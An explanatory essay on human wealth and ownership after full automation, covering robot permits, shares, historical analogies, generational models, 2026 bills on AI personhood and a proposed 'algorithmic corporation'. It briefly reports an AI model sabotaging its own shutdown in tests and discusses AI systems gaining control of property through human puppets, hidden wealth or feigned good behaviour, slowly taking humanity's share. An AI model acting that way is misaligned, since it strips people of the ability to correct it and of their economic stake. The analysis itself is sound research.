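If the law limited how many robots could be built, the right to build one could earn an income. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would cap the production of robots and computing hardware and sell tradable permits to build them. Suppose that under such a cap a $50,000 robot earns $10,000 a year after depreciation, when $2,500 a year would have been enough to get it built. The other $7,500 is economic rent, which goes to whoever holds the right to build. If that rent lasted forever, the right would be worth $150,000 at a 5% return, three times as much as the robot.

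The rent from permits might not last, because the plan limits the number of machines but not how much they can produce. In Song's simulation of a fixed stock of hardware, the rent vanished as the machines became more productive while demand stayed the same, and permits could lose their value in the same way. Who collects the rent depends on how the state issues the permits. Under the plan, the state auctions them and pays the money out to citizens, so much of the value goes to the public before any investor owns a permit. If the state gave the permits away instead, it would create a new class of rentiers. The income would disappear in both cases if the government lifted the cap.

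A patent is similar, except that it expires after a fixed period and competitors can often invent their way around it, which AI would presumably help them do. To live on patent income for long, a family would need a share in a firm that keeps producing new patents.

### Houses and shares

An ordinary house is probably the worst of the common assets to own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell points out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy, and isn't a luxury the very rich will compete for. Most of its value comes from an aging building, which robots could one day replace cheaply, and from being close to other people and their jobs. Little comes from the land itself. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owners still have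 somewhere to live, which is worth a good deal to them, but they can't expect economic growth to raise the home's rent or price much.

Shares are much more likely to earn an income, because firms own the machines. Trammell expects the dividends from an index fund, which holds shares in every large listed company, to rise with automation. Share prices might still fall. A share that pays $4 a year forever is worth $100 to an investor who wants a 4% return. If the dividend doubles to $8 but investors can now get 10% elsewhere, the share is worth $80. The owner's income has doubled, but a retiree who planned to sell the share would get a fifth less for it.

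An index fund also misses private firms. By Trammell's figures, their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. He attributes the rise largely to technology that outsiders find hard to value and that firms prefer not to describe in public. New firms built around AI may grow fastest, and they are often private during that growth.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

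Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital, so they were well placed to provide the enormous investment that industry needed. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why they still lost their position, and argues that humanity could lose its position in the same way.

Millidge's first explanation for why industrialists overtook landowners is that capital changed form. Factories and railways were riskier than farms, but they could earn far more and grow far larger than any estate. Industrialists who started with little became richer than families who had owned half a county. Landlords owned the scarce land under the factories, but most of the gain still went to the industrialists. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer almost the entire surplus, but he didn't know what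 a steelworks on the same field would earn, and other landlords were offering sites too. Millidge expects AI to create equally unfamiliar kinds of capital, and today's owners may be slow to invest in them.

Owning a little of every existing firm would still miss most of the growth in an economic revolution, Millidge argues, because that growth comes from new firms. Nobody today can buy into every startup in Silicon Valley, and a saver who reaches a few of them through a pension fund pays a chain of middlemen. Some of the most successful new firms also hardly need investors. Many industrialists, he writes, began with a small loan for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of its profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. AI firms seem to need investors more so far, because most founders can't afford to train a leading model themselves. That could change if AI makes it cheap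 to start a company.

One reply is that the European aristocracy did fine. Its heirs are still rich on average, many of them could live without working, and some of their ancestors became industrialists. But the families people remember are the ones that kept their money. The old landowning class was much larger than today's titled families, and revolutions, conquest and land reform ruined many of its members. Those losses count against this reply, but they don't support Millidge's point about indexing, since a revolutionary government could have seized factory shares too.

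A more hopeful reply is that the aristocrats lacked good advisers. If a fixed fraction of all industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the landowners, the landowners would have kept about that fraction of the new economy. AI systems that reliably served their human owners could do the same for them, removing much of the disadvantage of not understanding the new firms.

Millidge writes mainly about the aristocracy's share of wealth and power, while the reply about rich heirs concerns how much money they have. A family whose income grows tenfold while the economy grows a hundredfold becomes much richer but much less important. The best available figure supports Millidge on land itself. According to Trammell, the natural-resource share, now about 5%, was much higher in the distant past, so a family that kept its fields and bought nothing else fell behind. But neither Millidge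 nor his critics give figures on landed fortunes during industrialization, so we don't know how many families moved their money in time, and his claim that the class as a whole failed to diversify is plausible but unproven.

### Owning a slice of everything

A portfolio that followed the whole economy would hold every kind of capital in proportion to its value: listed shares from all countries, private firms of every age, land and mineral rights, and any permits the state had issued. It would also have to buy into new firms roughly as they appeared. Its owner would earn the average return on all capital, as the income identity assumes people do, without needing to know whether hardware, software or land would earn the highest return.

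If private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, ordinary savers can own a share of most of the other 81% through a broad index fund. The fund also gives them indirect stakes in some private firms, because some listed companies own parts of them, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. AI might also make it cheaper to value obscure firms and to pool small savings. But the private 19% probably includes a disproportionate number of the firms that will matter most, and a typical household's portfolio doesn't closely resemble even the index fund, because so much of its wealth is in its home.

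Moving that wealth gets harder the longer a household waits. People with few assets have usually bought shares out of their wages, a little each year. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats workers' saving as a fraction of what they earn from work, so if automation drives labor income to zero, their saving also falls to zero. A worker who saves 10% of a $70,000 salary can buy $7,000 of shares a year. After full automation, someone with $20,000 of shares would receive about $1,000 a year at a 5% return, and would probably need to spend it on groceries rather than more shares.

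## Why people could grow richer while their share shrinks

A family that owned a slice of everything would earn the average return on capital, but its share of the world's wealth could still shrink, because it would spend part of its return on food and holidays while other owners might reinvest all of theirs. Humanity's share as a whole could shrink for the same reason.

### The share formula

Suppose that people have no wages and live on their capital. Let *r* again be their return on capital, now including any rise in the price of what they own, *c* the fraction of their wealth that they spend each year, and *g* the growth rate of all wealth, whoever owns it. Then:

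**growth of human wealth = r − c**

**growth of the human share = r − c − g**

The second line is exact if growth compounds continuously and a close approximation at ordinary yearly rates. People get richer as long as *r* is larger than *c*, and their share falls as long as *g* is larger than *r − c*. Both can be true for a long time. Suppose people own 40% of all capital and every owner earns a 15% return each year, but people spend 8% of their wealth a year and other owners spend 3%. Human wealth then grows by 7% a year and other owners' wealth by 12%. After 50 years, people are 29 times as rich but hold about 6% of the total.

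If people own everything, human wealth is total wealth, so *g* equals *r − c* and the human share stays at 100%. Even if people spent so much that they all became poor, they would still own everything that was left. The human share can fall only if someone other than people owns some of the wealth.

AI systems are the obvious candidates to hold the share that people lose. The law doesn't let them own property now, so they would need either new rights or practical control over property that legally belongs to someone else. Emulations could also hold property, perhaps starting with the savings of the people they were copied from. Or the share could go to an organization that is accountable to no one. For example, a foundation could own all of a company's shares under a charter that requires an AI manager to reinvest every dollar. People could then draw no income from the company, even though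 no AI system owned any of it.

### Why ownership might persist

In the simplest model of ownership over time, people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever owns the inputs owns the output. If all owners reinvest everything, the economy grows and each owner's share stays the same. If some spend, their shares shrink until the most patient owners hold nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing. Someone who received 1% of the world's wealth today and reinvested all of it could still own 1% centuries from now.

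The model is badly wrong about history. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago is of little use in predicting who is rich today, and patient investors haven't taken over the world economy. The main reason is that most income has come from labor, which investors can't own as they own machines. Under full automation, a person with 1% of the world's capital would own about 1% of the machine workers and collect about 1% of what now counts as labor income. She might also be able to set her machines' goals so that they kept pursuing her plans after her death, which heirs often fail to do.

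The blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* applies a version of this argument to individuals. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by having a better idea. Everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and earns the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was. Anyone who became a trillionaire on AI shares just before that point would remain one.

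Even if everyone earns the same return, the distribution of wealth stays fixed only if rich and poor spend the same fraction of their wealth, and the poor can hardly afford to spend as small a fraction as the rich. At a return of 5%, someone who has $100,000 and spends $5,000 a year never gets richer, while someone who has $1 billion and spends $10 million a year doubles her fortune in about 18 years.

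The model also applies to any owner, human or not. If AI systems ended up with 5% of the world's capital during the transition, nothing in the model would ever return that 5% to people.

### How wealth leaks to new owners

Millidge, who drew the comparison with the landed aristocracy, doubts that the original owners could keep their share, because some of the wealth created in a growing economy always goes to newcomers. Suppose people own all the machines and rent them to independent AI agents for $100 a day. An agent that earns $100 a day with a machine has nothing left after paying the rent, but one that earns $150 keeps $50 and one that earns $300 keeps $200, and both of these can save up for machines of their own.

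To collect all the value that AI agents get from the machines they rent, the human owners would have to charge each agent exactly what the machine was worth to it. The owners don't know that figure, and the agents may not know it either. Even if all the owners formed a monopoly, they would have to guess. If they compete with one another, the rent falls and the agents keep more.

If 1% of all wealth goes to new owners each round, the original owners' share falls to 99% after one round, 98% after two and about half after 69. But if total wealth grows by 10% per round, it will be about 720 times as large after 69 rounds, making the original owners about 360 times as rich as when they started. Millidge expects most people to live far better during this period, even as their share falls toward zero.

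A round is roughly the time one wave of new firms takes to establish itself, so it has no fixed length. 69 rounds would fit into a lifetime if each took a year, but would take 1,380 years if each took 20. Millidge expects rapid growth to make the rounds shorter.

The result also depends heavily on whether new owners receive 1% of all wealth or only 1% of newly created wealth. In the second case, the original owners still hold half after about 760 rounds. But Millidge thinks established owners today keep less than half of the new value. If half of it goes to new owners, the original owners' share falls to 50% in 15 rounds, and they are then only about twice as rich. They can't become poorer in this case, because they keep what they already had. If new owners also take existing wealth, and growth is 10% per round, the original owners start getting poorer once they lose more than about 9% of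 all their wealth each round.

The historical evidence for leakage is good, but it shows wealth moving from some people to others. Industrialists and startup founders are human, so the human share stayed at 100%. For the argument to apply to humanity, AI agents must be able to keep what they earn. They may also be in a weaker position than the industrialists were, because few people knew how to run a steelworks, whereas a successful AI agent might be easy to copy. If a thousand copies of the third agent bid for the same machine, the rent rises to $300 and no wealth leaks.

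### If AI systems work for their owners

The earlier reply to Millidge about good advisers also applies to leakage, which stops if AI systems work faithfully for their owners. The third agent still makes $200 more than its rent, but that $200 belongs to its owner.

The reply assumes that people know how to build AI systems that do what their owners want. These faithful systems must also be as capable and as cheap as unfaithful ones, or the firms that use the unfaithful ones will win the market. The reply also assumes that nobody takes property by force and that nearly every AI system has a human owner, which rules out arrangements like the self-reinvesting foundation. If all of this holds, people could probably keep most of the capital even without a ban on unfaithful systems. Their share could still shrink if they spend a larger fraction of their wealth than the remaining nonhuman owners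 do. A faithful agent might advise its owner against selling shares to fund such spending, but it would presumably carry out the order.

### How later generations could end up poorer

People can also become worse off while owning all the capital. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. The young are unskilled and do work that machines can also do. They save half their wage to buy machines and training, which support them in the second period, and they spend everything before they die.

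Then machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The people who are already old own the machines and have the skills to run them, so their income soars. The wage of the young drops from 5.10 units to 2.53, and they save half as much as the generation before them. Because they can afford less training, the next generation has fewer skilled workers to work with, and its wage is only 2.03. (The published figures fit a slightly different production function from the one in the text, but the pattern is the same.)

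Total output ends up about 25% higher than before the machines improved, yet every later generation loses about a fifth of its lifetime welfare, as the model measures it. Its members consume about 60% less when young, though the high return on their small savings lets them consume almost 60% more when old. A measure that gave more weight to old age could show a gain instead.

Machines lower the wage of the young only if they are good substitutes for unskilled work but poor ones for skilled work. More exactly, the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labor has to exceed ε/θ, where ε is the elasticity between skilled labor and everything else, and θ is skilled workers' share of income. If ε is 1 and θ is 40%, the threshold is 2.5.

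*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) finds a clearer loss in a model of software. Programmers write code, which firms combine with machines to produce goods. At first each generation has to write all its code from scratch, but then an invention allows 70% of it to survive into the next generation. Pay rises by 7.6% in the resulting boom. But the old code stays in use, so programmers have to compete with code written by earlier generations. Savers also put money into existing code instead of new machines, and the stock of machines falls by 65%.

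| Fraction of income that workers save | Wages in the long run | National income | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −24.8% | −4.2% | worse off by 16.5% |
| 85% | −2.2% | +16.8% | better off |

In the second row, people's wages fall slightly, but they still gain because their large savings earn much more interest. Nobody loses in the long run if firms can freely replace machines with code.

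The simplest condition for impoverishment comes from Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*. Later generations lose if:

**capital share / (1 − capital share) > saving rate**

The capital share here refers to firms that still employ people, and the saving rate is the fraction of their income that the young save. If the capital share is one third, the left side is one half, so later generations lose unless the young save more than half their income, which hardly anyone does.

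A worker earns 100, spends 70 and saves 30, and her savings double to 60 by the time she retires. Then robots become twice as productive. Investors move money from the machines that workers use into robots, so the wage falls to 71, but savings now quadruple by retirement. A worker in the next generation spends 49 when young and 85 when old. In the model, this is a loss of about 13%. If workers had always saved 60% of their income, the same change would be a gain of about 7%.

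A tax on retirees can reverse the loss. When the robots improve, people who are already retired have 120 instead of the 60 they expected. The government takes 29 from them and gives it to the young, which brings young people's income back to 100. The young save 30 as before, have 120 in retirement, pay 29 of it to the next generation and keep 91. Everyone has at least as much when young as before the robots improved, and about 50% more when old. Sachs and Kotlikoff get a similar result from a single levy. The state takes about a fifth of the machines from the generation with the windfall, keeps them, and gives the income from them to each year's young people. In the first period this adds 6.07 to a wage of 2.53. Blunter policies may backfire, and Benzell and colleagues warn that restricting the supply of labor can make matters worse.

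All three models assume that owners spend their entire wealth before they die. If parents cared about their descendants as much as about themselves, a shortage of capital would push up interest rates and lead them to save more, and the decline would stop. Benzell and colleagues consider the evidence against such generosity very strong. Even if they are right about most families, a few rich owners who reinvest their profits could keep the capital stock growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income can pay for further automation without any help from workers. An advance in automation that lowers output can still bring breakaway closer if it moves enough income to owners who save.

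After breakaway, the economy can grow even if workers are too poor to save, so the models of decline describe partial automation better than full automation. In the more detailed version of their model, Sachs and colleagues find that small improvements in robots can hurt later generations, while large ones start growth that may continue indefinitely. But this growth won't make workers richer unless they own part of the economy.

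### More people, and wealth that no wage can rebuild

Population growth divides human wealth among more people, so wealth per person grows at *r − c − n*, where *n* is the population growth rate. The dilution is mild at ordinary birth rates. If human wealth grows by 7% a year and the population by 1%, wealth per person grows by about 6%.

Population growth could severely reduce each person's income if newcomers had a claim on common property. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes his argument that a population supporting its new members from a common pool will probably grow until resources run short. Suppose that 1,000 people share $50 million a year equally. One more child would bring its family almost $50,000 a year and cost everyone else about $50 each. Families that want many children would make up more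 of the population with each generation, until the payment was barely enough to live on.

Bostrom thinks this would happen eventually even without AI, but that digital minds would bring it about much sooner because programs can reproduce quickly. If one emulation made 1,000 copies of itself overnight and each had a claim on the pool, everyone's payment would halve by morning. Expanding into space wouldn't solve the problem because, as a commenter on the guide points out, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth always overtakes.

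Bostrom's solution is for parents to provide for their children from their own property. A couple with $2 million and four children would leave each child $500,000, and their neighbors would lose nothing. But children whose parents own nothing would start with nothing, and they could no longer make up for it by working. The guide quotes a proposal that the government buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18. That would help these children, but it would again draw on a common pool, so it would remain affordable only if the pool grew as fast as the number of newcomers.

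The proposal would also bar people from selling their portfolio for some time, since some would otherwise sell it and spend the money right away. Today someone who wastes an inheritance can work and save again, but that would not be possible after full automation. A person with $600,000 earning 5% would receive $30,000 a year, and if he spent $40,000 a year, his money would run out after about 28 years. He could also lose it all in a day to fraud or a bad investment.

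Without gifts or public payments, nobody who has lost everything can recover, so the number of people with no property can only rise. If one household in 200 loses everything each year, and its descendants inherit nothing, 39% of families own nothing after a century, however much richer the others have become. The human share falls if AI systems buy the property these families sell, and stays the same if other people buy it.

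## AI systems that own and save

To buy the property that human families sell, an AI system must be able to hold money. The most direct way to allow this would be legal personhood, the status that lets someone own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own name. The law gives this status to people and companies but not to AI systems.

A company is a legal person, so an AI system that runs one can control its property without having any rights itself. Normally the shareholders can replace the manager. But the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. It is unclear whether a court would let such a company survive. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone some way toward this by recognizing organizations governed through a "consensus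 algorithm" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). A trust could work similarly. Its trustee holds property for someone else or for a stated purpose, and the founder could require a human trustee to follow an AI system's instructions.

An AI system could hold cryptocurrency without any legal status, because whoever has the secret key can spend the coins and the network doesn't check whether that is a person. It would still need someone to hold the title to a factory it bought with them. It could also control money that belongs to others, for instance by running a firm's bank accounts. Growiec and colleagues think that managers might hand over such control voluntarily to keep up with competitors, and that AI systems might also act through human "puppets" or illegally.

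### The law in 2026

American legislatures have mostly tried to rule out personhood for AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed another 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki (2026) reported that Tennessee's bill, which excludes AI from the legal definition of a "natural person", passed both chambers in April and was awaiting the governor's signature late that month.

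Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The property ban would cover real estate, intellectual property and financial accounts, according to Landymore's *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage*. The bill was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri.

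Sponsors of bills to bar AI from legal personhood worry mostly about blame. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that a company shouldn't be able to blame its software for a car crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The Regulatory Review considers such laws premature because they permanently close a question researchers are still studying.

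These laws might do little to keep capital in human hands. Companies were never natural persons, so Tennessee's definition does not change the legal status of its algorithm-run organizations. Ohio's ban on AI leadership would go further, but a firm could still appoint a human director who signs whatever its AI system recommends.

### Whether to let AI systems own things

Arbel and colleagues want the law to give AI systems a regulated way to hold property. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid credential. The manager could issue limited credentials to other systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would record who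 owned each A-corp.

The aim is to make AI systems respond to the law. If a swarm of AI agents breaks into a neighbor's network, perhaps no person could have prevented it, so punishing someone would not deter the next swarm. But agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty that takes these away makes breaking the law a worse strategy, whether or not the agents feel anything.

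A lawful way to get rich might also make rebellion less attractive to AI systems, and A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop any A-corp that attacked the legal order. Goldstein and Salib have developed this argument in earlier papers on AI rights. Barnett, who forecasts a crash in wages, has similarly argued that AI systems without property rights would have more reason to overturn the legal system.

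A human owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close the company, so A-corps would not automatically move wealth from people to machines. But Arbel and colleagues expect that some owners would do better by letting their AI managers use part of the company's assets for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. If an A-corp that earned $1 million a year let its manager direct $50,000 of that money, and the manager invested it, a small part of the economy would start to grow outside human control.

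The main argument against the proposal is that nothing in it limits how large the AI-owned share of the economy could become. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and without A-corps they may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the revenue, and the tax might discourage less activity than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no use for leisure. Voters could also limit how large an A-corp grows. But these measures require people to keep political control over owners who are becoming richer than they are. AI companies also differ from A-corps in having human shareholders, so even very unequal ownership of them leaves the human share of the economy intact.

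Another objection is that an AI system with harmful goals might behave well until it had enough money to pursue them. The reply is that courts can monitor and seize registered wealth more easily than hidden wealth. This favors A-corps only if AI systems would otherwise accumulate hidden wealth.

### Why the most patient owner ends up with the capital

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if people differ in patience, society will eventually divide into a thrifty class that owns everything and a spendthrift class that lives at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. The households in his model live forever, earn wages, and cannot borrow against future wages. Each discounts the future at its own constant rate. A household with a rate of 5% values satisfaction a year from now about 5% less than the same satisfaction today.

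Suppose one household has a discount rate of 3% and the rest have 5%. At a return of 4%, the impatient households run down their capital while the patient one keeps adding to its own. The economy reaches a steady state only when the return falls to 3%. By then the patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

Full automation removes the wages that the impatient households live on. But it also means that the return need not fall as capital grows, so impatient owners may never want to run their capital down. With a constant return and no wages, standard preferences give:

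**growth of an owner's wealth = (r − d) / γ**

Here *d* is the owner's discount rate, and γ measures how strongly she prefers steady spending to spending little now and much more later. If γ is 1 for everyone and the return is 15%, an owner with a discount rate of 5% gets 10% richer each year, and one with a rate of 3% gets 12% richer. The first owner keeps getting richer, but her share of total wealth tends to zero.

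In such an economy, the owner who reinvests the most wins, whatever the reason, and that isn't always the most patient owner. Someone with a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 3 expects to be much richer later and wants to enjoy some of that wealth now, so her wealth grows by only 4% a year, more slowly than that of an owner with a discount rate of 5% and a γ of 1. Trammell and Patel likewise expect the winners among wealthy families to be those who save the most and invest for long-run returns. Human founders would no longer break up old fortunes, but AI entrepreneurs could if they were able to own property.

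### Investing better than others

Owners can also increase their share of wealth by investing well. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if investors all save the same fraction of their wealth, the market gradually moves wealth to those whose investments come closest to the Kelly rule. Under this rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, investors size their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes it grow fastest in the long run.

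Suppose a bet wins 60% of the time and either doubles the stake or loses it. The Kelly rule is to bet 20% of your wealth each time. If you start with $1,000 and win 120 of 200 bets, following the rule leaves you with about $56,000. Betting 5% each time leaves you with about $5,800, and betting 50% leaves you with about a dollar, despite the favorable odds.

In a 2006 paper, Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save. If investors can trade on every possible event and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, survival no longer depends on attitudes to risk, only on patience and accurate beliefs. Enough patience can make up for somewhat inaccurate beliefs. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, an investor who is too optimistic about returns may save so much that she outlasts better-informed rivals.

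A family that lives on its portfolio may be unable to follow the Kelly rule, because a run of losses could leave it without money for food. An AI system with low running costs could take more risk. But people don't need to invest unusually well to keep up, since owning a share of all assets, including new firms, would earn them the average return.

### How fast a small gap adds up

Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth, AI systems hold the other 1%, and people's wealth grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly. The gap might arise because people spend 3 points more of their wealth and earn 2 points less on it. With continuous compounding, after *t* years:

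**human wealth / AI wealth = 99 × e^(−0.05t)**

The human share is still 89% after 50 years but falls to 40% after 100 years and 0.45% after 200. The table shows the results for other gaps.

| Gap in yearly growth | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Falls to half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 98% | 97% | 93% | 460 years |
| 2 points | 97% | 93% | 64% | 230 years |
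| 5 points | 89% | 40% | 0.45% | 92 years |
| 10 points | 40% | 0.45% | 0.00002% | 46 years |

The size of the gap matters more than how much AI systems own at the start. With a gap of 5 percentage points, the human share would fall to half after 92 years if AI systems started with 1%, and after 138 years if they started with 0.1%. If they started with 1% and the gap were half as large, it would take 184 years.

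### Foreign owners as a model for AI owners

Growiec and colleagues include outside owners in their model of hardware and cognition. If outsiders own a fraction of a country's capital, its residents receive capital income only from the rest, whether the outsiders are foreigners or autonomous AI systems.

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property, and both people and AI systems accumulate machines. They expect the human share of this economy to shrink toward zero. AI systems would capture all the extra growth, which they might reinvest in computing hardware and robots or spend on improving their own software. Inequality among people might fall after an initial rise, but only because the human economy would not be growing.

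This result arises because people in the dual economy run their machines with human workers and use AI at most as a tool, not because of differences in saving. If they could hire advanced AI to operate their machines, their capital could earn the same return as everyone else's, and their share would depend on how much they spent and how much wealth passed to new owners. The dual economy applies to people who have little access to the best AI, either because its owners keep it for themselves or because people choose to do without it.

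Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019) treats people and AI agents alike as entities that use up resources and supply services. He argues that AI agents could produce and consume large amounts of output without human customers, so their economy wouldn't stop if people lost their buying power. In later work that Growiec and colleagues discuss, Korinek and Lockwood find that consumption taxes could play a leading role while labor income is falling. But if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax capital directly.

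In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulates 2,000 households in a country that uses foreign AI. The AI's foreign owner charges a license fee of about 13% of national output, uses the money to buy shares in the country's capital, and ends up with about 70% of the capital stock. Its share reaches 82% if it can charge more as automation spreads, and 95 to 99% if AI also takes over a growing part of total production.

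Reinvestment alone doesn't produce this result. In a simpler version of the simulation without the license fee, foreigners start with 60% of the capital, but domestic savers and the government gradually buy them out. The fee gives the foreign owner extra income that other savers can't match. If the country taxes the fee at 30% and gives the money to residents, the foreign share ends at about 40%. A 15% tax on income from robots only lowers the foreign share to 64%, because it doesn't apply to the fee.

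The main simulation has no trade in goods, so the owner can spend the fee only on local assets. When Wossnig opens the economy to trade, the owner can take some of its income home as goods. If the owner takes home all its income, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but less money is invested locally and output falls to roughly 70 to 75% of its closed-economy level. If the owner takes home only part of the fee, it ends up owning between zero and 70% of the capital.

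An AI owner would have the same effect because the simulation does not depend on the owner being human. If it kept buying shares, people would own less and less of the capital. The world as a whole has no foreign country to send goods to, but an AI system could spend its income on, say, enormous computer simulations that were of no use to anyone else. People would then keep more of the capital but have fewer goods.

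The direction of the effects is more informative than the exact percentages, because Wossnig describes the size of the fee as illustrative. He also assumes that shares sell at book value, so local owners never hold out for a higher price as the foreigner buys up the economy.

### Would AI systems save?

Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any goal requires resources, but not every goal gives a system a reason to save them. A system that has to book a flight needs money today and has no use for it next year. Saving for a century makes sense only for a goal that lies far in the future or has no natural limit, such as doing as much scientific research as possible.

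Saving also makes sense for an AI system only if something will be around to spend the money on the system's goal. Developers may replace a model after a year or two, and its successor may have different goals. Even an exact copy might not be enough. As Arbel and colleagues explain, a system's goal may be to be the one that helps a user, in which case a copy's help wouldn't count, just as most climbers wouldn't be satisfied if a friend reached the summit for them.

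In tests from 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. That is evidence that a model may try to keep running, but weak evidence about whether it would save for the distant future. Developers also have a commercial reason to build systems that give their earnings to customers instead of keeping them.

Yet the human share could collapse even if most AI systems never saved anything. Suppose that AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and that long-term savers hold only a thousandth of that. If the savers' wealth grows 5 points faster than everyone else's, they hold half of all wealth after about 230 years. The small number of savers delays this outcome by well over a century but doesn't prevent it. A-corps could speed it up if owners let AI managers keep part of the income and if, as Arbel and colleagues expect, companies that waste their resources go out of business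 while careful ones survive.

The calculation requires the AI savers to keep their property and goals for more than two centuries. During that time, a government could confiscate their wealth or their owners could retrain them. Legal ownership is therefore important, because an AI system that controls its owner's bank account may lose the money as soon as the owner notices, whereas a recognized property right would let it keep accumulating wealth openly.

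### Making people equally patient

People could keep up by putting their wealth into trusts that reinvest most of the return and pay out a fixed fraction each year, much as university endowments do. In the earlier example, everyone earned 15%, but people spent 8% of their wealth a year while other owners spent only 3%. If a trust limits people's spending to 3% too, their share of total wealth stops shrinking.

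Under the rule, someone with $1 million must at first cut her spending from $80,000 a year to $30,000. But her wealth grows by 12% a year instead of 7%, so after about 20 years she can spend more than she could have without the rule. After 50 years, she or her heirs can spend about $12 million a year instead of $2.6 million.

A person with $100,000 would have to live on $3,000 in the first year, which is impossible in most rich countries without other income. A public fund could save on behalf of people who own little, but voters would have to accept lower payments for two decades. Private trusts face similar pressure from heirs who want their money sooner. An AI trustee could follow the rule without giving in to this pressure, though a court or legislature could still change the rule.

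Trusts also can't fully match the saving rate of AI owners that spend almost nothing, since people need to consume something. But if people started with 99% of all wealth and spent just half a percentage point more of their wealth each year than AI owners did, they would still own half after about 900 years. Keeping the difference that small should become easier as people grow richer and necessities take up a smaller fraction of their wealth.

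Taxing AI systems' wealth would also help people keep their share. If people held 40% of all wealth and their wealth grew 5 percentage points a year more slowly than that of AI systems, a yearly 2% tax on AI-held wealth could keep the human share constant. The tax would lower the growth of AI-held wealth by 2 points, and the revenue would raise the growth of human wealth by 3 points if people invested all of it.

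## Humans as investors in an economy of brain emulations

Emulations would probably want property more than most AI systems would, since each would remember being a person with a bank account and plans for retirement. The most detailed account of people living as rentiers, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), is also about an economy of emulations. Hanson assumes that someone can scan a human brain, run a working model of it on a cheap computer and copy the model like any other file. He uses standard economics, physics and sociology to work out what would happen next. Most of the book is about the emulations' own lives, but Hanson also concludes that people would be rich, unemployed and dependent on their investments.

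### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

A firm that needs another engineer usually has to hire one away from another employer, which keeps engineers' pay high. With emulations, it could rent a computer and load a copy of an engineer who already knows the job. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another. Hanson thinks that scans of about 1,000 people would create enough competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Rare skills would no longer raise pay much, because a copy of a surgeon costs no more to make than a copy of a clerk. If an emulation costs $2,000 a year to run and wages settle at $3,000, a person who has to buy food and rent a home can't compete.

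The argument goes back to Hanson's growth model of 2001, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which covers intelligent machines of any kind. In its simplest version, output is:

**Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U**

In Hanson's model, the economy uses human labor, computers that can replace it, ordinary computers and other capital. While computers are expensive, nobody builds the kind that replaces workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once that kind is worth building, investors buy both kinds until they earn the same return. A worker then earns only what a computer earns, and that falls along with the price of computers. Hanson assumes this price halves every two years. At that rate, a wage of $60,000 drops to $30,000 after two years and to less than $2,000 after ten.

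Output grows much faster after the change:

**growth of output = (a + α′h + γ′p) / (1 − β − γ′)**

Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *h* is population growth (1.5%), *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%), and β is 0.5. Before machines replace workers, labor's exponent α′ is 0.25 and the computer exponent γ′ is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, labor's exponent is added to that of computers, so α′ is zero and γ′ is 0.27. Output then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, because falling computer prices matter far more and the economy can build workers as it builds everything else.

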